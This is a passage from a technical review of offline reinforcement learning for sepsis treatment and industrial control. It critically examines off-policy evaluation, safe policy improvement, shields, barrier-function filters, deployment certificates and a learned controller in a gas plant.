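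Jeter and colleagues overstate their criticism when they write that importance sampling taught the policy to avoid treating very sick patients. Importance sampling affected training only through the choice among 500 versions of the policy. But they are right that if the policy disagrees with the doctors in hard cases, those cases drop out of its score, while the doctors' score includes every death.

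Jeter and colleagues also objected to the reward, which depends only on whether the patient survives to day 90. Vasopressors act on blood pressure almost at once, and a policy trained on this reward has little chance to learn the connection. The four-hour blocks make this worse. If a patient's pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives vasopressors, all within one block, the record may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug. In their own reconstruction, they show a patient whose pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period while the policy advised no treatment.

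Komorowski and colleagues rejected the example because it came from a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and because one patient is weak evidence either way. Their defence of the reward was stronger. Trials have shown that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can go with worse survival later, and patients care about survival. Survival is therefore the right goal, but their critics also have a point, because such a distant reward is harder to learn from than short-term measures, even if those may be the wrong goal.

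Two other results in the reply are weaker evidence than they seem. The group used the transition table to simulate 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' treatments and obtained a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. This match does not show what other treatments would do. The group also showed that more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, but this leaves 237 states in which at most 5 per cent had received it.

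The two groups hardly differed on the main issue. Komorowski and colleagues called off-policy evaluation very difficult, described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing before any clinical use.

### Fitted and doubly robust estimates

Importance sampling wastes data because it needs whole courses of treatment that match the new policy's choices. Fitted evaluation uses every transition. It trains a critic by bootstrapping from the action that the new policy would choose in the next state, then averages the critic's estimates over the patients' first states. The policy stays fixed, so training does not keep shifting it towards overestimated actions, but the value of an action that no doctor ever took is still a guess. Fitted evaluation assumes that the data cover the policy's actions and that the critic's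 form can represent their true values. Simulating patients with a learned model requires much the same assumptions.

A doubly robust estimate starts from such a prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. If the whole course of treatment counts as one choice, the formula is

estimate = average prediction under the new policy + (1/N) · Σ wₙ · (Rₙ − predicted outcomeₙ)

In the example with 10,000 patients, suppose a model predicts 95 per cent survival under the new policy, and by chance 12 records match instead of 10, with 11 survivors. Plain importance sampling estimates survival at 113 per cent. The doubly robust method corrects the model's 95 per cent using the weighted difference between the 11 survivors and the 11.4 predicted for those 12 records, which gives 91 per cent. For long courses of treatment, it makes this correction at every step.

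A doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices are right. Usually both are slightly wrong, and then this guarantee fails. An unrecorded reason for treatment makes both wrong at once. When very few records match the learned policy, there is also little data with which to correct the model. In the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, the estimate from the model alone was about 70 for the learned policy, although even a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50 for stays of normal length. The weighted doubly robust estimate kept some of this upward bias and rated the learned policy above the doctors, while the weighted estimate without a model did not rate it higher.

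All these methods are more reliable when rewards are frequent. Gottesman and colleagues contrast sepsis with diabetes, where each step in which blood sugar stays in range could earn a reward, so even a short stretch of recorded actions that match the policy's is informative. Most industrial plants also allow frequent rewards. But with 22 continuous settings, as in the data centre's Room A, no recorded action exactly matches the policy's, so an engineer has to rely on a fitted critic or a model.

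### Offline Guarded Safe RL

If a policy can be judged only where doctors have acted similarly, one answer is to train it to stay close to what they did. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this by modeling sepsis treatment as a constrained Markov decision process with two kinds of cost, one for departing from the recorded data and one for endangering the patient.

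The "guardian" supplies the first. It estimates how densely the records cover each combination of state and dose, and searches for a threshold below which a chosen share of the recorded combinations fall. Any combination below the threshold counts as outside the data and incurs a cost of 1. The policy must keep its expected total of these costs under a limit. If an average of 0.1 combinations per patient fall outside the data, at most one patient in ten can have any.

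Unlike conservative Q-learning's penalty, the guardian also covers unfamiliar states, which can result from a series of familiar treatments. It works only during training, so it does not block doses at the bedside as a safety filter would. It also relies on density, which measures how common a case is, and the sickest patients are rare. If a patient arrives in an unusual state, there may be no dose inside the guarded region.

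The second kind of cost encodes two physiological limits: oxygen saturation of at least 92 per cent, and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour, or 35 millilitres an hour for a 70-kilogram patient. Fixed rules calculate these costs from the predicted state, so the policy needs no cost labels. As in other constrained problems, the constraint limits only the average cost over patients.

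The reward at each step is 1 divided by the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24. This gives the policy the frequent feedback that Jeter and colleagues wanted, along with the risk that Komorowski and colleagues described. Because the reward is a reciprocal, it barely rises when the sickest patients improve. A drop in the score from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, but a drop from 12 to 11 raises it by less than 0.008.

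Yan and colleagues keep 13 variables in the state, selected mainly because they correlate with SOFA. They leave out blood pressure, although doctors give vasopressors to raise it. MIMIC-III contains blood pressure, so they dropped a confounder that was available in the data. Gottesman and colleagues had warned against this kind of simplification.

According to the theory, a policy that meets the constraints stays within the data with high probability, but the published condition on the amount of data looks too easy to meet. For a margin of 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence, it requires only 16 records. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for such bounds, would require about 23,000 because it squares the margin instead of the number of records. The published condition may have the square in the wrong place. The bound on errors in predicted reward and cost has a different problem, which is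 that it depends on the model's smoothing width raised to the power of 28. Even with 380,000 records and a width of 0.5, the relevant term is about 57, far too large to guarantee anything.

### What the 78 per cent measures

Yan and colleagues report that their policy reduced estimated mortality by 78 per cent, from 6.32 per cent under standard care to 1.38 per cent, and raised the reward by 51 per cent. No patient was treated under the policy, and estimated mortality is the share of simulated patients who reached a state labelled as dead within the simulated period. The simulator predicts each next state by looking up similar cases in the records, and the policy was trained in the same type of model. As with DCVerse's digital twin, the policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors, which would then appear in the evaluation as lower mortality.

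The records also cover only 20 four-hour blocks, a little over three days. The 6.32 per cent mortality for standard care compares with 18.9 per cent at 90 days among Komorowski and colleagues' patients from the same database. A treatment that only delayed death beyond the three-day window would look like a success. The published uncertainty of 0.48 points comes from repeating the training with five random seeds, so it does not account for simulator errors or confounding.

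Another row of the results shows that the simulator can be unreliable outside the data. A version with the two physiological limits but without the guardian changed the fluid dose by an average of 49,200 from one block to the next, which is 49 litres if the unit is millilitres, as the doctors' average of 648 suggests. Yet the simulator showed fewer patients with low oxygen or low urine output than under standard care. This is a good reason to use the guardian, and it also means that meeting a limit in the simulator is weak evidence of safety.

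The full method agreed with the doctors' doses in 55 per cent of blocks. If agreement were independent from block to block, the method would match the doctors throughout a 13-block stay about once in 2,400 times, or in fewer than two of the roughly 3,800 stays in a test set. Real agreement probably comes in runs, which would make full matches more common, but importance sampling could still hardly check the 78 per cent. Conservative Q-learning with the guardian agreed with the doctors 91 per cent of the time, and the same calculation gives over 1,000 matching test stays. The records could therefore be used to test this policy, but its estimated mortality of 5.53 per cent is only a small improvement, much less than the one estimated for the full method.

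### Choosing settings without a trial

The same problem arises well before the policy is finished. In every offline project, developers have to choose a penalty strength, a network size and when to stop training, and these choices can determine whether the policy works at all. The performance of Levine and colleagues' robot improved and then collapsed as training continued. When developers have only recorded data, each comparison between candidate policies is another off-policy evaluation.

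Training error measures how well the critic fits recorded actions, but the danger lies in its estimates for other actions, so a falling training error is not enough to judge a policy. Choosing the policy with the highest predicted value favours overestimated policies, just as training favours overestimated actions. If 500 policies are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the policy with the highest estimate will appear about 15 points better than it is.

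Komorowski and colleagues ranked 500 versions of their policy by the lower bound on each one's estimated value, then tested the winner on a second database. Ranking by the lower bound penalizes uncertain estimates, and the second database removes most of the bias that comes from picking the highest scorer. The second test can't remove a bias that both databases share, such as the one that arises because sicker patients receive more drugs.

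Even an algorithm's random starting point can change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure four times, each with a different random start for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent. The records gave no basis for preferring one version over another.

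For a plant or a hospital, this favours methods with few settings, fixed before anyone looks at the results, and policies close enough to current practice to be evaluated from the records. Gottesman and colleagues also suggest offering several reasonable treatments per state instead of one, which increases the number of matching records and leaves the final choice to the doctor. Some methods release a new policy only if a high-confidence bound shows an improvement. If the process tolerates it, engineers can also choose between two candidates by running both briefly, as in the before-and-after tests at power stations.

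### Trials with patients

No trial published up to October 2026 appears to have tested how a learned sepsis treatment policy affects patients. Reviews, including *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* from June, still list prospective evaluation as a step before deployment. Researchers continue to publish new policies tested only on recorded data. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to train a policy for steroid doses on one American database and validated it on another.

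The most prominent recent study, OVISS, by Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor. According to the commentary *ABC'S of AI*, it covered more than 14,000 patients and projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81. The commentary also explains the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and death to account for a result. By the usual approximation, an odds ratio of 0.81 gives an E-value of 1.46, expressed as a risk ratio, and severity of illness could easily be linked that strongly to both. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in mortality, though they did not test this rule for when to start it.

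Researchers have tested how doctors respond to the AI Clinician. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 24 patient scenarios on paper. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined mannequins and received safe or unsafe dosing advice. Such experiments are useful preparation for advisory use because they can show whether doctors catch bad advice, but they can't show whether good advice saves patients' lives.

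Hospitals have used alerts that warn of sepsis without recommending a dose, and studies of these alerts illustrate why randomisation matters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted within three hours on an alert called TREWS than when they did not. But the staff chose which alerts to act on, so confounding is again possible. A trial of a different alert, for septic shock, introduced it at hospital sites in random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that 39.0 per cent of patients in one group and 38.9 per cent in the other received the early treatment.

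Randomised trials of sepsis treatment are feasible. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned patients either to larger volumes of fluid or to less fluid with early vasopressors. On average, the AI Clinician also shifted doses towards less fluid and more vasopressor. The trial compared two fixed strategies, so it can't show whether adjusting the balance for each patient helps. A trial of a learned policy could use the same design, with doctors shown the policy's advice in one group and giving usual care in the other. It would measure the effect of the advice as doctors use it, including when they ignore it.

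## Guarantees drawn from data: policy improvement, shields and safety filters

A hospital or plant must decide whether a learned policy is fit to try before a trial can measure what it does. Several groups want to base that decision on a guarantee calculated from records or simulated runs. The guarantee may be that the new policy will do at least as well as the old one, that it will never take an action judged unsafe, or that its failure rate is below a stated number. A policy can meet one of these guarantees and fail the others. For example, if a boiler's reward counts only efficiency, a policy that burns less coal but overheats the steam more often counts as an improvement on the old one, even though its failure rate is too high.

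### At least as good as the old policy

Researchers call the first promise safe policy improvement. In symbols it reads

Pr( J(π_new) ≥ J(π_old) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where J is a policy's average return on the real system, ζ is a tolerated loss and δ is the accepted chance of error. The real system is fixed, so the chance comes from the data. With δ at 0.05, at most one dataset in twenty would mislead the method into releasing a policy that is worse than the old one by more than ζ.

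The most direct way to keep this promise is to test each candidate and release it only if it passes. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) builds a general framework on this idea. The user defines the behaviour to avoid and the acceptable probability that it occurs. The algorithm picks a candidate using one part of the data and calculates a high-confidence bound on its behaviour from the rest. If the bound does not meet the requirement, the algorithm returns no solution. Stanford News (2019) reported on an algorithm of this kind for people with diabetes, which the group was not yet ready to test on real patients.

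The test is valid only if the second part of the data played no role in choosing the candidate. Suppose an engineer tries 20 candidates, none better than the old policy, on the same test data, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one candidate passes.

For controllers, the bound often comes from importance sampling, which has the weaknesses that the sepsis studies exposed. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, note that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of a run. A method that never returned a policy would also satisfy the guarantee, so a user needs to know how often a method returns one. Laroche and colleagues compared their method with two that depend on a different safety test, and that test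 failed every time.

SPIBB decides separately for each action in each state. If an action has more records than a threshold N, SPIBB uses its estimated value. If it has fewer, SPIBB keeps the probability that the old policy gave it. An invented example with a threshold of 10 shows the result for one state.

| Valve movement | Records | Old policy | Estimated value | SPIBB | Looser variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
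| Hold | 60 | 60% | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Open slightly | 30 | 30% | 7 | 90% | 94% |
| Open wide | 6 | 6% | 9 | 6% | 6% |
| Close | 4 | 4% | 2 | 4% | 0% |

Opening the valve wide has the highest estimate, but six records are too few to trust that estimate, so the action's probability stays at 6 per cent. SPIBB gives the combined probability of the two well-recorded actions to the better one. The looser variant can also reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action that looks bad, but can never increase it.

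Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB keeps the promise, with a tolerated loss of

ζ = 4V_max / (1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · ln(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ) ) − estimated improvement

V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first test problem is a grid of 25 squares with four moves and γ at 0.95. With δ at 0.05 and the threshold N at 10, the first term is about 181 times V_max. No policy can be worse than another by more than twice V_max, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to a tenth of V_max would require raising N to about 33 million, and SPIBB would then copy the old policy for any action with fewer records than that.

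Researchers nevertheless use low thresholds. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, chose 10 because it seemed the best compromise in their experiments. The evidence for SPIBB is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each problem, and SPIBB beat the existing methods on both the average result and the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs. The looser variant, which the proof does not cover, was even safer than the version it does cover.

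SPIBB also assumes that the old policy is acceptable, because it copies that policy in states with few records, which are often the dangerous ones. If operators handled a rare pressure surge badly, SPIBB would copy their response.

### Shields computed from records

A shield blocks any action that fails a safety calculation before the controller can take it. The calculation normally needs a model of the system with known probabilities. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build this model from recorded data, then use SPIBB to improve the old policy using only the permitted actions.

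They start by counting. If an action led to overheating in 5 of 100 records, the estimated probability is about 5 per cent, and Hoeffding's inequality puts a margin around it:

margin = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2n )

Here n is the number of records of that action in that state, and δ_T is the accepted chance of error for a single transition. The method divides a total chance of error, 10 per cent in the experiments, among all possible transitions. A system with 64 states, four actions and three outcomes per action has 768 possible transitions. For this system, the margin is 22 percentage points with 100 records and 7 with 1,000. With 100 records, the true probability of overheating could therefore be as high as 27 per cent.

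Next, the engineer marks the unsafe states and a target, such as a finished batch. For each action, an algorithm calculates the lowest probability, under any model inside the margins, of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state. This calculation assumes that the controller takes the safest actions afterwards. The shield permits the action if this worst-case probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the largest acceptable risk. The shield also changes SPIBB's fallback by removing the blocked actions from the old policy and spreading their probability equally over the permitted ones.

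Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with 90 per cent confidence at this setting, a permitted action meets the same standard on the real system. The proof requires a correct list of unsafe states and at least one permitted action in every state. The engineer must also know which transitions are possible. If the engineer omits a possible pump failure from these transitions, the model gives it a probability of zero.

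The standard applies to one action at a time and does not account for risks that the controller has already taken. Suppose a shortcut carries a 10 per cent risk of overheating, a safe route is always available afterwards, and θ is 20 per cent. The shield permits the shortcut every time. A policy that takes it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of overheating, even though the shield permits every action.

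Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, close this gap with a budget that the shield carries from step to step. In the example, the budget b starts at 20 per cent, and the budget b′ that remains after a successful shortcut must satisfy

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · b′ ≤ b

The first shortcut leaves a budget of 11.1 per cent and the second leaves 1.2 per cent. A third would need at least 10 per cent, so the shield allows it only at random, about one time in eight, which keeps the total risk within 20 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use margins around learned probabilities, and prove that their shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case within those margins. They report that a leading shield built on estimates without margins can exceed the limit.

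Galesloot and colleagues tested their simpler shield on four simulated problems. Three have 26 to 64 states and require a controller to cross a random network with traps, hold a boat near a waterfall, or cross a frozen lake with holes. The fourth is a Pacman maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states. They added the shield to SPIBB and to DUIPI, a method that penalizes actions with uncertain estimates, and repeated every experiment 1,000 times.

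The shield helped most when data were scarce. It raised the average return, and usually raised the average of the worst ten runs by more. At every dataset size in the maze, the worst ten shielded runs had a higher average return than all the unshielded runs. On the lake, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With enough data, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

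These results measure return, and Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from it because only unsafe states carry a negative reward. A negative average return proves that a policy sometimes enters an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive average can still do so, because frequent successes can outweigh occasional accidents.

The largest gains also come from datasets so small that the proof probably does not apply. With ten records of an action, the margin in the 64-state example is 69 percentage points. Few risky actions could then meet the θ of 20 per cent used in three of the problems, let alone the 1 per cent used in the maze. Where no action qualifies, the method permits those that come closest, which is sensible but which the theorem does not cover. Part of the gain may come from the engineer's list of possible transitions, which plain SPIBB does not use.

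### Correcting an action with a barrier function

A shield of this kind needs a finite list of states, and a boiler with more than 100 continuous readings has none. For continuous systems, control engineers often use a control barrier function B, which gives every state a number that is zero or positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. The controller must satisfy the barrier condition

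dB/dt + k · B ≥ 0

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes and k is a positive constant. Far inside the safe region, B may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where B is zero, it may not fall at all.

Suppose a heated vessel has a temperature limit of 100 °C, B is the distance to that limit, and k is 0.1 per minute. The vessel cools by 2 °C a minute with the heater off, and each kilowatt of heating adds 0.5 °C a minute. At 90 °C, B is 10, so the temperature may rise by at most kB, or 1 °C a minute, which allows 6 kW. If the policy proposes 4 kW, the filter leaves it unchanged, but it reduces a proposal of 10 kW to 6 kW. At 98 °C the filter allows at most 4.4 kW, and at 100 °C it allows 4 kW, which holds the temperature steady. With several controls, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the combination closest to the proposal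 that satisfies the condition.

Distance to the limit works as a barrier only if the equipment can stop the rise at once. For a vehicle that can no longer stop before it reaches the lorry, B must already be negative. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn such a function from recorded data, starting from the rule

B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), maximum over actions of B(x′) }

where ℓ is the present safety margin, negative during a violation, and x′ is the next state. This is FISOR's measure of the worst moment ahead, with the signs reversed. FISOR uses it to train a policy, whereas V-OCBF uses it to correct actions in operation, whatever policy proposes them.

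Like FISOR, V-OCBF learns only from recorded transitions and gives more weight to the best outcomes among them. Lucky outcomes, such as close passes on an empty road, can therefore make the region beside the lorry look safer than it is. Tayal and colleagues recognise this and avoid relying on the single best outcome, because that would make the problem worse.

The filter also needs an estimate of how each control changes B, so a second network learns the system's dynamics from the same records. This may be hard with ordinary logs. In the Chinese data centre, fans and water valves moved together, so a filter using a network trained on those logs could not reliably choose which of them to adjust.

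The main test used a simulated vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle.

| Controller | Runs without a violation | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned policy alone | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Cloned policy with V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |
| The same, with the true dynamics | 99.5% | 55.9 |

The filter cut the policy's failure rate from half its runs to about one in 58, and the reward rose as well. Using the true dynamics removed most of the remaining failures, which suggests that errors in the learned dynamics caused them. V-OCBF also had the fewest violations on five simulated robots with a speed limit.

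Tayal and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safe region from one step to the next if the barrier and its rates of change are exact. A trained network only approximates both, and they acknowledge that their barrier is not a formally verified certificate. The barrier condition can also be impossible to satisfy when the equipment is too weak, for example if a cooler at full power cannot stop the temperature from rising.

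### What a clean record proves

A perfect test record would still leave some doubt about the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

After n independent runs without a violation, an engineer can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n. Three hundred clean runs rule out rates above 1 per cent. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 clean runs. The 20 test runs DSRL gives each policy rule out only rates above about 14 per cent, even if all are clean. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

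The rule is unreliable for successive entries in a log because it multiplies the chances of success together, which is valid only if the results are independent. In the data centre, an aisle at 23 °C will almost certainly still be below 25 °C five minutes later, so the second reading adds hardly any evidence. The cooling policy ran for more than 2,000 hours with a reading every five minutes, or about 24,000 readings without an observed violation. Applying the rule to these readings would put the chance of a violation at any reading below 0.0125 per cent, a bound that the data do not justify.

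One remedy is to count longer blocks as trials. If conditions in the room change enough from day to day for each day to be a separate trial, 2,000 hours contain 83 trials, and the bound is 3.6 per cent of days. Another remedy is to estimate how many independent readings the log is equivalent to. For the average of a series in which neighbouring readings have a correlation of r, a common approximation is n(1 − r)/(1 + r). With r at 0.99, the 24,000 readings are equivalent to about 120. This is only a rough guide for rare violations, and neither remedy helps if all the days fall in one mild season.

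The runs must also come from the policy being evaluated. Ten years of safe logs put an upper bound on the failure rate of the operators who produced them, not on that of a new policy trained on the logs. Retraining changes the policy, so the count of runs must then restart from zero.

### DEPLOY-RL: a certificate from simulated runs

Few operators could collect 30,000 runs from a plant before making a decision, but a simulator can produce many more runs than a plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated runs to decide whether a trained policy may take over from a conventional controller. The operator first writes a "contract" that lists the disturbances the policy must handle, such as sensor noise, delays and drift, and how common each is. The contract also sets the largest acceptable failure probability, 5 per cent by default, and names a conventional controller to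 fall back on.

Each simulated run gets a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 · violation rate + 0.3 · tail risk + 0.2 · recovery time)

Recovery time is a fraction of the run's length, and a run fails if it scores below 0.8. In principle, a policy could break a limit 40 per cent of the time and still score 0.8 if the other two terms were zero, though they rarely would be in such a run. The certificate covers failures of this weighted score, so a single violation may not count as a failure.

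Testing conditions at random wastes runs on cases that are obviously safe or hopeless. DEPLOY-RL fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untested condition, the model predicts a score and how uncertain that prediction is. The next simulation goes to the condition with the highest value of

−|predicted score − 0.8| + β · uncertainty + γ · importance

The first term favours conditions near the boundary between passing and failing, the second favours those where the model is uncertain, and the third favours those that are common according to the contract. The third term can reach 10 under the published settings, while the first never exceeds zero, so the search may choose a common condition far from the boundary over a rare one on it.

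The search took 152 simulations on average. Jang and colleagues claim that it roughly halves the number of simulations needed, which is true compared with two other methods that took 280 and 320. But an established method for finding such boundaries took 185, so the search used 18 per cent fewer than its closest competitor.

A neural network then turns the search results into a predicted risk p̂ for the policy. To find out how far to trust the network, the group applies it to 500 other policies whose failure rates they have measured in separate simulations. This is conformal calibration, which sets a safety margin from the errors on earlier cases. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of the contract's conditions. The error is zero for a safe policy and 1 − p̂ for an unsafe one. With the 500 errors in ascending order, the margin q is the 451st, so at most 49 are larger.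 The decision follows from p̂ and q:

- Deploy the policy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05.
- Reject it if p̂ alone is above 0.05.
- Otherwise abstain and use the conventional controller.

An unsafe policy can pass only if p̂ is at most 0.05 − q, in which case its error is at least 0.95 + q and exceeds the margin q. A new policy from the same source as the 500 has an error larger than q at most 10 per cent of the time, so at most 10 per cent of all policies submitted will be both unsafe and deployed.

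This guarantee is weaker than an operator might expect. If the procedure approved only one policy in five, half of the approved policies could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold. It also assumes that the new policy is a typical product of the same training process as the 500 calibration policies, which came from 18 combinations of settings, each trained from many random starting points. An operator would normally submit the best of several policies, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of selection breaks the assumption.

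The group tested DEPLOY-RL on two simulations, not on a real process. One was a paper manufacturer's digital twin with 18 sensors and three actuators, where the limits apply to the paper's weight and moisture. The other was Tennessee Eastman, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables. The group reports that, on average, 4.4 per cent of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, against 8.6 per cent for the best rival test, and that it reached a definite decision on 88.6 per cent of policies.

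The certificate weakened quickly when conditions departed from the contract. The share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2 per cent with a 10 per cent mismatch and to 19.4 per cent with a 30 per cent mismatch, though regular recalibration reduced the 19.4 per cent to 9.2 per cent. Correlation over time also weakened the certificate, as it does the 3/n rule. With correlated data, the share of unsafe approvals was 8.2 per cent, and it fell to 6.1 per cent when the calibration treated neighbouring data as blocks.

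The fallback controller also needs evidence that it is safe. Jang and colleagues used a cautious form of model predictive control with tightened limits. Without the extra tightening, this kind of controller scored 11.2 per cent on the measure for unsafe approvals, worse than the learned policies that DEPLOY-RL approved. They recommend checking the twin against the plant and running the policy in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its commands are not carried out.

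### Learning after deployment

Offline-to-online learning keeps improving a policy after deployment, using records of the policy's own actions that offline training lacked. These records can correct the critic's errors, but the policy has to collect them on the real equipment, so the danger of trial and error returns in a milder form.

In *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose separating learning from safety enforcement. A learner is trained to maximize reward without any safety penalty, and a guardian replaces each forbidden action it proposes with the nearest permitted one. An earlier version, *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail. The system stores the corrected action, not the learner's proposal. The critic considers only permitted actions when estimating future reward, since the others will never reach the equipment.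 Training uses mostly old records at first and gradually moves to an equal mix of old and new.

Cai and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind, in their idealised form, converge to the best values achievable within the rule. The proof assumes that someone has supplied the rule as a function that marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden. The method does not learn from the records which actions are dangerous, despite the phrase "data-driven safety enforcement" in the 2026 title.

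The main experiments use 26 Atari video games, which are very different from industrial equipment. The method's average score was about three times the human level and 46 per cent above that of an earlier method that also mixes old and new data. In a test on the game Seaquest, half the runs had a violation within 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 steps for the best competing method. If every executed action obeyed the rule, as the design guarantees, these violations must have come from something the rule did not cover.

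The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could supply a better rule where a finite list of states can describe a plant's safety. It applies both during and after learning, and engineers can relax it as new records narrow the margins around its probabilities. But each new version has its own chance of error. With twelve monthly versions, each with 95 per cent confidence, the probability that at least one is faulty could be as high as 60 per cent, so engineers have to divide the accepted error among them.

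Continued learning also conflicts with the 3/n rule. A policy that changes every month has a record of at most about 30 separate days, which cannot rule out a violation on one day in ten. Keeping the filter fixed while the learner changes partly solves this, because the filter can build up a longer record. But that record covers only actions that earlier learners proposed. If the filter wrongly permits a dangerous action that earns a high reward, a later learner is likely to find it.

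## Gas plant, factory and drilling rigs: other ways into service

Three controllers that reached real equipment offer a test of the claim that recorded data is the practical route. One runs part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia and another ran the heating of a research factory in Germany, and both learned in simulators. Only the third, which advises drillers on land rigs, learned directly from logs.

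### Several agents in one gas plant

Natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. An acid gas removal unit washes them out with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases so that the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several learned agents were directly controlling this process at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili plant.

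Yokogawa trained the agents and checked their behaviour in a simulator it had built of the plant. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the unit. Because each new agent changes the conditions for those already running, introducing them gradually also shows which addition caused a problem.

The agents work through the plant's control system, CENTUM VP. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the interlocks stayed intact. Interlocks are conventional protections that force equipment into a safe state whatever the controller commands, so a bad decision should end in a shutdown rather than an accident. But shutdowns are expensive, and an agent that saves steam by running closer to a limit could cause more of them. The companies don't report how many shutdowns occurred before or after the change.

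Yokogawa initially reported 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less power use, steadier operation and much less manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Engineer Live repeats the figures and calls them preliminary. Neither source gives the length of the comparison or the purity of the treated gas. Purity matters because using less amine leaves less margin for removing hydrogen sulphide.

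### How FKDPP learns

The agents use factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Its core, dynamic policy programming, changes the policy gradually. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022), which uses the method on robots, gives the quantity to maximise as the average of

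r + γ · V(s′) − (1/η) · log( π(a | s) / π_old(a | s) )

Here r is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and η sets how freely the new policy may depart from the old one, π_old. Some offline methods use a similar penalty to keep a policy near the recorded behaviour. In dynamic policy programming, however, the reference policy changes as learning proceeds, so after many rounds the agent can end up far from anything an operator did.

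The algorithm stores a preference Ψ for each action in each state. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) derives the update

Ψ_new(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) + r + γ · Ψ̄(s′) − Ψ̄(s)

where Ψ̄ is the average preference in a state under the current policy (strictly, the rule averages over the possible next states). The probability of an action is proportional to exp(ηΨ). Suppose a valve can open or stay shut, opening it earns a reward of 1, leaving it shut earns 0, and the run then ends. With η at 1 and equal preferences at the start, the probability of opening the valve rises from 50 to 73, 88 and 95 per cent over three rounds. A method that always took the action with the highest estimate would switch completely after the first.

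Since the preferences add up from round to round, random errors partly cancel. A mistake that the simulator makes every time does not.

The other two words in the name describe how the algorithm handles large plants. "Factorial" means that it splits up the action space, so five valves with five positions each give it 25 individual settings to consider instead of 3,125 combinations. "Kernel" means that it estimates the preferences in a new state from those in similar states. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tests a close relative of FKDPP on a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, and credits dynamic policy programming with stable learning from few samples.

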